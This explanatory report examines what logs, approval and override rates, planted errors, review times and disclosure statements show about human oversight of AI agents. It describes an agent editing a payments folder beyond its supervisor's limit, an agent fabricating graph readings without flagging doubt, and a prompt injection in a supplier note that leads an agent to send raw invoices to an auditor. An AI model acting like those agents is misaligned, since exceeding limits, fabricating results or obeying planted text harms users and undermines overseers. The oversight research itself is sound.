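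The Act also leaves much of the detail open. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with a bank to turn the Act's requirements into a checklist because the Act offers little operational guidance (*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, 2026). *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, such as the claim that a person approves every email. International and European standards on AI logging were close to completion in September 2026 and may help.

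The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns deployers that an organisation chart is not evidence of oversight. It asks for a named reviewer, their authority to decide, the event that should trigger their intervention, the escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. That record is the most valuable item because a company could write down the other four before any oversight took place.

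### A detailed specimen

Kainan and Hershman's scheme, Agentic Process Evidence, is far more specific than the Act. It relies on the kind of registry that their employer, JFrog, sells for storing and releasing software. They describe the scheme's components but report no results from operating them. The specification is still useful because it lists every field and gives filled-in examples.

Each agent run produces a session log, which must contain an identifier, the name and version of the harness (the program that connects the model to its tools), and a timeline of events. Typical events are the user's prompt, the model's written reasoning, each tool call with its arguments and result, and the agent's reply. The fields for the model the user requested and the model that ran are optional, although one purpose of the scheme is to trace faults back to a model.

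When the agent writes a file, the log can store a fingerprint of it, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if the contents change. In JFrog's example, the fingerprint recorded after the agent wrote its new code is that of an empty file. This is probably a placeholder, since the example is invented, but an investigator who found the same mismatch in a real log would know that something had gone wrong.

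Someone investigating a faulty program usually starts with the program and has to find the sessions behind it. JFrog's scheme therefore adds an attestation, a digitally signed statement about how something was produced or checked. It identifies one outcome, such as a commit, and lists the address and fingerprint of the log from each session that contributed to it. In the example, three sessions led to one commit that limits how fast anyone can send orders to an online shop. An investigator who has the commit can find all three logs and check whether anyone has altered them since. If a tool turns out to be compromised, she can also look up every session that used it and every commit that resulted.

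The scheme keeps the logs and the signing key out of the agent's reach. A checkpoint before release blocks any commit whose evidence is missing or doesn't match. The logging software can record only the calls that pass through it, though, so the logs would omit any agent run that bypassed it.

### A name in the reviewer field

The attestation must name an owner, the person accountable for the outcome, and can name reviewers. In JFrog's supervised example, both fields contain the same address, ada@myorg.com. In an unsupervised version of the example, the agent makes the same commit without any human review.

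The two versions are hard to tell apart. The session logs printed for the supervised and unsupervised versions contain the same prompt, word for word, and no other human contribution. The supervised version also cites two logs that JFrog doesn't print. In the attestation, only the field with Ada's address records a review.

An address in that field doesn't show whether Ada read the code, what was on her screen or when she looked at it. The entry would be the same if she had approved the change on her phone without opening it. A company can set the checkpoint to block any commit without a reviewer, as JFrog suggests, but that only guarantees that each entry will include a reviewer's name.

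Software for nuclear facilities has stricter rules, under which Ada couldn't review her own work. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes how these rules were applied to AI agents at the Idaho National Laboratory. The program there simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through materials in fusion plants. Each change must refer to a written description of its purpose and design, and the session logs are stored in the same repository as the code. A human other than the originator must verify the result, and an AI review can't replace this check.

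Bhave and colleagues tried this on two new test cases. In the first, the agent left a term out of an equation, following an ambiguity in the original paper, and so overestimated how much tritium stayed trapped. Human review and further testing caught the error, which automated checks alone had missed. In the second, the agent had to read measurements off a graph and made some of them up without expressing any doubt, so someone read the graph by hand instead.

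These corrections are much better evidence of control than a name is, because they show that a person noticed a specific error and changed the result, much as the Munich claimant did when he objected to the colour of the fingers. But both cases came from the team that designed the rules, and both had published measurements to check against. Most commercial code has nothing comparable, which makes it harder for a reviewer to notice an error and for anyone else to tell that she missed one.

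A log could also record what the reviewer had to check. *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) proposes this for scientific papers written with AI help. It defines eight points at which the paper's human owner must approve the work, and lists the grounds for refusal and the log requirements for each. A reviewer can tick such a list without thinking, but if a fault turns up later, the log will show which check she said she had made.

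### Permission for a particular action

A different group of schemes records who gave an agent permission to act. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, wrote one for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Under their draft, the agent has its own identity instead of borrowing a person's password. When it acts for someone, it carries a permission that names that person too. An audit record must contain at least:

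- the agent's identity
- the person or system it acts for, if any
- the tool or resource it wants to use
- the action it requests, and whether the system allowed it
- the time and a number that links related records
- any assessment of risk that influenced the decision
- any withdrawal of permission or other remedy, and the reason

This would stop a bank from confusing an agent's payment with its owner's. However, the list doesn't include the details that determine an action's effect, such as who receives an email, as Zhao and colleagues note about a later version of the draft. A record could therefore show that Ada let the agent send email without showing that she approved a particular message.

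Kasselman and colleagues also say that a click on "confirm" in the agent's own window counts as authorisation only if the agent ties it to a grant, a permission issued by a separate authorisation server. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email. On 4 March a user called Alvarez approves a grant that names a recipient and the fingerprint of an attachment. The agent sends the email three seconds later, and the firm's mail gateway records that the same file went to the same recipient, so three systems hold matching records.

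Two days later the agent emails a document to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation under Alvarez's name, but the authorisation server has no grant for the email. If the server's log is complete, that one email disproves the firm's claim under its own policy. Alvarez may well have clicked to confirm and meant it, but the only record of the click comes from the agent's interface.

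Even the matching records from 4 March can't show that Alvarez opened the attachment. Zhao and colleagues accept that records can't show what an approver understood, however complete they are. That seems slightly too pessimistic, since an approver's pointed question or correction can reveal a good deal about what they understood. A grant has no field for either, so the session log would have to contain them.

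An approval also has to stay linked to what the person approved. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) lists information that can get lost when work passes from one step or agent to another, including which items the approval covered and any conditions on it. Suppose Ada approves three of five changes and the agent hands the job to a second agent. If the second agent receives only the word "approved", it may make all five changes.

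### Three sessions and one approval

The following log extends JFrog's example with entries of the kind that its reviewer field leaves out. It is invented and shortened.

| Time | Entry | Does it bear on control? |
|---|---|---|
| 08:40, before session 1 | Ada writes: "At most 20 orders a minute per customer. Change only the orders folder. Ask before adding outside code." | Yes: she set the goal and limits beforehand |
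| 08:51, session 1 | The agent reads the coding guidelines and the orders folder | No: this is only activity |
| 08:58, session 1 | The agent offers to count orders by customer account or by internet address. Ada asks what would happen to an office whose staff share one address. The agent answers that they would share one allowance, and she chooses accounts | Yes: she had alternatives and asked a question before choosing |
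| 09:12, session 2 | The agent asks to install an outside package. Ada refuses, and it writes the code without the package | Yes: her refusal changed what happened |
| 09:20, session 2 | The agent runs 42 tests, and the code passes them all | No: this is evidence about the code |
| 09:24, session 2 | The agent starts editing a file in the payments folder. Ada presses stop, no further tool calls follow, and she restores the file | Yes: the stop worked |
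| 09:35, session 3 | The agent finishes the code, with access only to the orders folder | Yes: Ada's limit is now a technical restriction |
| 09:50, approval screen | The screen displays all 118 changed lines, the test results and a warning that wholesale customers will exceed the limit. Ada opens each of the three files | Yes: she had the relevant information in front of her |
| 09:57 | Ada raises the limit for wholesale customers to 200, and the agent changes the code accordingly | Yes: she made a change |
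| 10:02 | Ada approves the commit | Hardly, by itself |
| 10:03 | The company's code platform releases a commit with the same fingerprint | Only indirectly: it shows that she approved what the company released |

Without the rows marked "yes", the log would still be accurate, but it would show only that an agent read some files and ran some tests, and that a person approved the result. It would look the same if Ada's only involvement had been a single click at ten o'clock.

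The question at 08:58 is good evidence because it would be hard to ask about a shared office without understanding how the two designs differ. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that logs include the plans an agent rejected, which would help an investigator understand the agent. But Ada had no chance to choose a plan that the model rejected by itself, so the log should distinguish such plans from the options she saw.

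The entry at 09:24 shows that Ada's note alone did not control the agent, which had ignored a written limit. It is also the strongest evidence of control in the log, because she noticed the problem while she could still intervene, and the agent stopped. The log must include the time of every tool call so that a reader can check that none followed the stop. On some days an agent may do nothing that its supervisor needs to refuse or stop, and the log would then need other evidence, such as a scheduled test of the stop button.

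The log should store what the approval screen displayed. An entry that reads "changes shown to user" could mean all 118 lines or a favorable two-sentence summary. The agent warned about wholesale customers, so Ada can't claim to have discovered the problem. But she decided what to do about it, and that decision matters more for control than it would for authorship.

If the agent's software wrote every row, others would have to trust a single source. Zhao and colleagues recommend a second source that the agent can't influence. Here, the code platform could record the release, and the system that manages permissions could record the refusal at 09:12 and the restriction at 09:35. The company would need to keep a dated copy of the 08:40 note where the agent can't edit it. There is no obvious second source for a record of Ada's question.

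### What a full log costs

The simplest problem with keeping logs is storage, since Bhave and colleagues found that raw session logs accumulate quickly. They suggest keeping recent logs in full and simplifying or compressing older ones, although AI-written summaries had obscured some of the agent's decisions. Compressing logs is safer than simplifying them because it reduces their size without removing anything.

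Logs also collect personal data. An agent that handles refunds will record customers' names, addresses and complaints. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log is a high-value target for that reason. Kasselman and colleagues advise against logging full access tokens, the digital keys that carry an agent's permissions, because a thief might be able to reuse them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes giving each reader a different view. A customer would see only the action that concerned her, its stated basis, who was responsible and how to seek a remedy, while an auditor would also see permissions, software versions and overrides.

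Data protection law limits how long organisations may keep such data, and it can override the AI Act's six-month minimum. JFrog responds that the signed attestation survives if someone deletes the logs. The attestation preserves the names, the tools and the result, but most of the entries in Ada's log that are relevant to control would be gone. The fingerprint of a deleted log can confirm that a copy kept by someone else matches the original, but it can't restore the contents.

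The log also affects Ada's privacy, because it records her questions, screens and pauses minute by minute. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace, but it doesn't cover what managers may do with the logs. If managers use them to rank supervisors by speed, supervisors will stop asking questions, and the logs will lose some of their best evidence.

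Companies may also want to withhold logs to protect trade secrets. In JFrog's customer-service example, an agent takes 17 seconds to deny a refund, and no person reviews the decision. The scheme lets the company leave the session log out of the attestation if the log contains another firm's product secret. A customer who disputed the refusal might then see only a one-line summary that the agent had applied the 14-day refund policy. Letting a court or an independent auditor read the log in confidence would protect the secret with much less harm to the customer.

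Companies may worry most about lawsuits. In the United States, each side can demand relevant records from the other in a process called discovery, as in the Cigna lawsuit. Ada's employer could use the 09:24 entry to show that its stop button worked, but a customer whose payment had failed that morning could use the same entry to show that the agent had been in the payments code. US courts can penalise a party for losing electronic records that it should have kept for a lawsuit, but the duty to keep records doesn't generally require a company to create them. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to log less.

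Under the rules that Zhao and colleagues propose for judging claims, a company with something to hide is better off without the log. One proven exception is enough to contradict a claim that a person approves every email. But if the authorisation server's log for the relevant hour was lost in a storage migration, and no other record shows a grant, the verdict on an email from that hour is "undecidable". This is correct as a matter of evidence, because a missing record doesn't prove that nobody approved the email.

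Zhao and colleagues leave open who should bear the uncertainty when records are incomplete. Usually it should be whoever could have kept the records, as when Uber failed to show the Amsterdam Court of Appeal what its risk team had done. JFrog's checkpoint applies a similar rule earlier by blocking the release of code whose evidence is missing. That is practical for software, whose release can be delayed, but less so for an agent that answers customers within seconds. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events, but apparently not what a supervisor saw, asked or refused. Companies will have little reason to record that unless they expect to lose cases without it.

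## What do approvals, review times and overrides reveal about oversight?

Even if a company never recorded what its supervisors saw or asked, it can usually count how often they approved an agent's work, how long they took and how often they overruled it. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suspects that many users click through by reflex, but it also says most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, which an attentive user would approve too.

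### One rate, three unknowns

An override rate depends on how often the system is wrong, how many of its errors the reviewer catches, and how often she rejects good work. Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong, h the share of those that she catches, and f the share of good outputs that she wrongly rejects. Her override rate r is then:

r = p·h + (1 − p)·f

Here p·h is the errors she catches, and (1 − p)·f is the good work she rejects. A company normally knows only r, and very different reviewers can have the same r:

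| Outputs that are wrong (p) | Errors caught (h) | Good outputs rejected (f) | Override rate (r) | Wrong outputs approved, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 0 |
| 20% | 10% | 0% | 2% | 180 |
| 20% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 196 |

The reviewer in the bottom row rejects every fiftieth output without looking at any of them, so her override rate would be 2 per cent however good the system was. *Keeping an Eye on AI* treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person tells cases that warrant intervention from cases that don't. In those terms, real review means h is well above f, and r can't show whether it is.

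A high override rate doesn't prove meaningful control either. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in the courts, reports that judges often depart from an algorithm's advice. But in a study of 62 judges, only some did better than the algorithm, and another study found that a defendant's race and employment helped predict when judges departed from the advice at sentencing. The overrides show that the judges had power over the outcome, but not that they were correcting mistakes.

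*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing the override rate with the system's measured error rate, and concludes that an operator who never overrides a system known to make errors is not reviewing it. This conclusion holds only if the operator has seen enough cases. If 1 per cent of outputs are wrong, even a perfect reviewer has an 82 per cent chance of finding nothing to reject among 20 outputs. Among 500, the chance is below 1 per cent, so a record with no overrides would be hard to explain.

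### Planting mistakes

A company can measure h by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases and checking whether reviewers catch them. Airports have done this for years. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes how software projects images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-ray pictures of passengers' bags, and how airports use the results to identify screeners who miss too many. Many countries require this practice.

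Suppose a company hides 60 wrong refunds among those its agent proposes, and the supervisor catches 45. Her catch rate, h, is 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 63 to 84 per cent. Suppose she also rejects a share, r, of 2 per cent of the real refunds, and never rejects a good one. The share of real refunds that are wrong, p, is then r/h, or about 2.7 per cent. She misses a quarter of these, so she approves about 7 wrong refunds in every 1,000 real ones. Across the confidence interval for h, that figure ranges from about 4 to 12.

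The result depends heavily on the assumption that she never rejects a good refund. If she rejected 1 per cent of good refunds, the same figures would imply that only about 3 wrong refunds in 1,000 get through. The company should therefore also include cases it knows to be correct and count how many she rejects.

Several recent experiments have planted errors in AI agents' work. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 Python programmers a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that still passed the basic checks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant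 through 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond the task. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) showed 80 volunteers an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| Experiment | What the reviewer saw | Errors caught (h) | Good outputs rejected (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
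| Anthropic | A permission request during a coding session | 14% | – |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code that had passed basic checks | 39% | – |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | A short description of the next action | 45% | 8% |
| Hossain and colleagues, new interface | The user's instruction, the exact action and its combined effect with earlier steps | 76% | 14% |
| Yan, approval of every action | A plain description of each action | 60% | 6% |

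People evidently can catch an agent's errors, but there is no general catch rate that a company could use. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers found and fixed 8 per cent of the defects on one task and 75 per cent on another. A supervisor's score of 45 out of 60 therefore applies only to mistakes like the ones her company planted. Beginners in Python found and fixed 17 per cent of the defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A supervisor's years of using agents would therefore be poor evidence that she can review their work.

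People can also disagree about what counts as an error. In Yan's experiment, 88 per cent of the people who approved each action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do. Some of them may have thought the call was a good idea.

In Anthropic's figures, users rejected 3 per cent of commands (r) and testers caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous ones (h). If users caught dangerous commands at the testers' rate and rejected nothing else, 22 per cent of all commands would have to be dangerous, which is hardly believable. Either real users catch far more than the testers, who had no project of their own at stake, or most of the commands users reject are harmless ones they didn't want. Both are probably true to some extent.

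### What seeded errors can get wrong

Errors planted to test reviewers may be easier to catch than real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues studied airport images because flaws in projecting a fake weapon into an image can make it look unrealistic. A screener who learns what the fakes look like could catch nearly all of them and still miss a real gun. A company can avoid part of this problem by planting an agent's own past mistakes instead of invented ones.

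Real errors that come to light later can also be used to check how reviewers did on planted errors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record, for each AI-generated output in their research, whether a human reviewed it and what defects anyone later found in it. If reviewers correctly rejected 20 faulty outputs but approved another 20 that turned out to be faulty, they caught at most half of the faulty outputs, and less than half if others remain undiscovered. This is true whatever they scored on the planted errors.

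Seeding also changes how people review. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. When only 10 per cent of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51 per cent of them on average, and a majority vote among seven students did even worse. People who rarely see an error become less inclined to report one. The 76 per cent in the table above comes from an experiment in which half of the requests were bad, so it may be too high for ordinary work.

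In a second experiment, Epping and colleagues gave 290 people on a medical image-labelling platform immediate feedback on some of the images they labelled. Raising the share of cancerous cells among these images from 20 to 50 per cent led participants to miss fewer cancerous cells in the other images, but also to raise more false alarms. Regularly planting errors and giving feedback may therefore improve a supervisor's reviewing, but the catch rate from a month with many planted errors is a poor guide to the catch rate in a month with none. Dissanayake and colleagues saw a similar effect on a small scale. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects directly after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between.

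*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws, such as a hidden backdoor in a code change, throughout the work of agents at the leading AI companies and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. It notes that no company has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

### Too fast to have read it

If a reviewer approved a document faster than anyone could have read it, the recorded time shows that she did not review it. The plaintiffs suing Cigna make this argument about its doctors, citing their 1.2 seconds per claim. A longer time doesn't prove that a review took place, because the reviewer may have spent it on something else.

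The minimum review time has to be realistic. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) repeats a guideline that nobody should review code faster than 200 lines an hour. At that rate, Ada, the supervisor in the invented log of a coding agent, would have needed 35 minutes for her 118 lines. She approved them 12 minutes after the approval screen appeared. That doesn't show that her review was a sham, because the guideline is about careful inspection and she had followed the work since early morning. A recorded time should refute a review only if it is too short even for a quick reader who knows the material, such as five seconds for 118 lines.

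Most companies record how long a pull request (a proposed code change that colleagues can review) stays open before someone approves it, not how long reviewers spend reading it. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a financial technology start-up, points out that this interval can include time when the programmer was still writing the code. The study therefore asked the company's two engineers whether they read every changed line.

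Long response times can be misleading, and in *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) they weren't a sign of closer reading. The study followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 per cent fewer comments on individual lines, yet the time before they responded grew 3.5-fold. The study's explanation is that changes waited longer in a queue and got less attention once a reviewer opened them. Better code from the agents could also explain the higher approval rate. The study checked that the changes hadn't become smaller, but that doesn't rule out an improvement in the code.

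A long review time is stronger evidence of oversight when the reviewer also left comments. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), reviewers took longer over AI agents' changes that affected security, and wrote an average of 2.5 comments on each, compared with 1.0 on other changes. This is decent evidence that people review more carefully when the stakes are higher.

The time a reviewer spends working on a task is more informative than the time the task spends in a queue. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the difference must be time spent fixing the code. They were not typing for 62 per cent of the time when they resolved the defect, compared with 43 per cent when they missed it. Software that counts pauses as idleness would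 therefore give some of the best reviewers low marks.

Participants' confidence was nearly useless as evidence that they had caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer who testifies that she was sure the output was correct may be honest and still have missed the error. Asking how thoroughly she checked would be a little more useful, since participants rated their thoroughness higher on the tasks where they caught the defect.

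### A company that doubled its output

Approval figures can change quickly when an agent produces more than people can read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. It covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Output per developer roughly doubled, and the total number of pull requests tripled. The number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

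The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but roughly doubled their number of approvals without a comment.

Silent approvals don't prove that reviewers had started to rubber-stamp, because a reviewer may read good code carefully and have nothing to say. The share of changes that the company later reversed didn't rise, and AI-written changes got about 9 per cent more human comments than comparable changes by people. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a larger analysis, of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code. But a company reverses a change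 only after someone has noticed a problem, and He and colleagues warn that their measures miss some defects and don't detect code that is hard to maintain. Planting the same kinds of error before and after June 2025 would have shown whether reviewers were catching fewer of them.

An average can also hide low review rates among some contributors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI projects, someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The gap between these and AI-assisted pull requests was typically only about 8 percentage points, and it vanished when the study weighted contributors equally. But for contributors who run fleets of agents, the share reviewed by someone else fell below 30 per cent.

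### Agreeing with the machine

A reviewer can read every word and still defer to the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

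Even experts can be swayed by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The suggestions were right at first, but 12 of the last 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced. Real products may be wrong less often, so these figures don't transfer directly to hospitals, but they show that the right qualifications and enough time don't guarantee an independent judgement.

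Other studies found much less deference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants first identified an object themselves, then saw the AI system's answer. One group switched to a wrong answer at a rate of 9.0 per cent, and the other at 3.9 per cent. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reported a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases for specialists. Doctors' notes looked much the same with and without the chatbot, which is evidence against wholesale copying but doesn't show that the doctors would have caught a wrong assessment.

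*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends having the reviewer write down her own judgement before she sees the machine's, to tell agreement from deference. Suppose a claims reviewer does this for 200 claims, disagrees with the software on 30 and then adopts its answer in 28 of them. Her override rate is 1 per cent. If the software was right about nearly all of the 28, she was sensible to change her mind, but if it was right about only half, she was deferring to it. Deciding each case from scratch uses up much of the time the software was meant to save, so a company might require it only for a random sample.

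### Interrupting instead of approving

Some heavy users of agents would say that all this measures the wrong thing, because nobody should oversee an agent by approving its actions one at a time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) takes this view and describes effective oversight as "being in a position to intervene when it matters". New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupt it more, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic reads this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening.

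The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new ones. New users can refuse a command when the agent asks, so they have less need to interrupt it. Not every interruption is a correction. About 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, while 17 per cent came from users who found it slow, stuck or excessive, and 7 per cent from users who already had enough help to continue alone.

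The claim that single actions are the wrong unit to review has better support. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Text hidden in a supplier's note misleads the agent into copying the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks harmless by itself. In their experiment, reviewers who saw only an ordinary prompt approved 55 per cent of the bad requests. Those who saw the original instruction and a full log approved 32.5 per cent, and those who used an interface that spelled out the combined effect approved 24 per cent. Reviewers also took less time with the interface than with the log, 33 seconds against 39. Each group had only 20 people, so the difference in error rates between the interface and the log could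 be due to chance.

Users also seem to exercise more judgement over plans than over actions. They reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3 per cent of requests to take a single action. The higher rate shows that users often exercise their power to reject plans, but like any override rate, it doesn't measure how many bad plans they catch.

In Yan's experiment, by contrast, people who decided on each action blocked 60 per cent of those that went beyond the task. People who instead set rules in advance for whole categories, such as spending money or deleting something, blocked only 40 per cent. Most of their rules required the assistant to ask first, and when it asked about actions that went beyond the task, they approved two-thirds of them. Approving each action may work well only when there are few to review. Yan's participants had just 18 decisions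 to make. Anthropic's testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic used its results to justify replacing most of these requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The company has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption, but the difference is too large to dismiss. The check can make an agent safer, but a blocked command is not evidence that the user controlled anything. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several studies in which agents working with a person did better than agents working alone.

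Different records are needed when a supervisor monitors an agent instead of approving its actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that they watch an agent more or less closely depending on how risky the task feels and on their trust, time and fatigue. The log should therefore show when the supervisor had the session open, which alerts reached her and when she read them, and it should separate risky tasks from routine ones. When she interrupts the agent, the log should record the interruption as fully as Ada's log recorded her stop, along with what the supervisor told the agent.

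An interruption rate has the same three unknowns as an override rate, so these records also need a count of the times she should have stepped in but didn't. A later audit of complete sessions can find some of those times, and seeded errors can reveal more. For example, the company could have the agent start editing a forbidden folder in a test copy of the system and time how long she takes to stop it. If the agent would do the damage within eight seconds and she usually needs twenty, she can't prevent the harm even though she is paying attention, and the company should require her approval before that kind of action.

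## What do disclosure statements and digital signatures prove?

Planting errors to test reviewers takes effort, so an organisation that wants to reassure the public will usually publish a statement instead. Most of these statements disclose that the organisation used AI, not that a person controlled the result. Many journals and conferences now require such disclosures from researchers. In *Inspectable AI for Science*, Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues (2026) point out that authors write these disclosures themselves, in broad categories like "language editing", and that nobody can verify them. They cite a study that found 100 references to non-existent works in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Readers could not have learned from a note about language editing whether anyone had checked those references. An author who honestly discloses AI use can also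 lose some of her readers' trust, much as copyright applicants who do so lose part of their claim.

### Review in place of a label

Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, anyone who professionally uses AI to generate or alter text, and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose that the text is artificial. This doesn't cover a fantasy novel, but it does cover an AI-written summary of a town council's decision on a newspaper's website. The duty does not apply if the text has "undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. The newspaper can therefore leave the summary unlabelled if an editor has reviewed it and the newspaper holds editorial responsibility.

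Under guidelines from the European Commission (2026), this review requires someone with relevant knowledge to deliberately examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check the facts. It is not enough to correct the grammar, give cursory approval, have another AI system check the text or rely on "the mere existence of an editorial policy". If an AI system makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies.

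The paperwork is much lighter. Companies can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. Its requirements for publishers who rely on the exception shrank with each version. The first draft (European Commission, 2025) required them to record the date of the review and identify the version the reviewer approved. The second draft, released in March (European Commission, 2026), dropped both items but still required documentation that the texts had been reviewed.

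The final version, which the European Commission (2026) published in June, requires a review policy that names whoever holds editorial responsibility and outlines the publisher's measures and staff for review. It expressly exempts signatories from documenting individual reviews. Media companies that already follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures.

A publisher can therefore satisfy the code with a good policy, although under the guidelines a policy alone is not a review. If a regulator doubted a particular article, it would have to look for other evidence, such as the editor's notes. Requiring so little is reasonable in some respects, because small publishers have few staff and journalists must protect their sources. But dropping the approved version seems a mistake, because unless a publisher can show what the editor approved, nobody can tell whether an AI system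 changed the text afterwards. One line per article would be enough and would reveal nothing about sources.

The labelling duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and publishers don't have to label older texts. Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains that a postponement to 2 December covered only providers' separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI output, and only for systems already on the market. The part of that duty that requires watermark detectors to work together applies from 2 February 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An article may lack a label because a human wrote it, because an editor reviewed an AI draft, or because the publisher ignored the rule.

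### Signing off on code

The EU's marking duty does not cover source code, so software projects write their own rules. For example, the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding a "Signed-off-by" line to a change. Only a human can, because the line certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a declaration about the contributor's right to submit the code. The human must also review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

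The line is ordinary text that anyone can type, not a digital signature as its name suggests, and it doesn't show whether the person read the code. *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS, 2026) reports that Sasha Levin, the developer who promised to put the rule in writing, did not commit to enforcing it. The line is still useful because it identifies a person who has agreed to answer for the change. That meets half of the tracing condition, but the person must also understand what the system can do, and a name is no evidence of that.

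The kernel's developers have argued more about a second line, "Assisted-by", which discloses AI help. The Linux kernel documentation for version 7.0 required the line to include the agent's name and the model's version. In July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM", for large language model. He argued that the longer form gave software companies free advertising and added little or no useful information. At least one copy of the Linux kernel documentation now has the short form. syzbot, an automated service that tests kernel changes, also holds a proposal to delete the section. At least one maintainer was removing the lines before accepting changes, according to a message accompanying Brauner's proposal.

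Brauner is right about human control. A model's name doesn't show what the submitter checked. But if a model turned out to make a dangerous kind of mistake, the longer line would have helped developers find the code that model had worked on.

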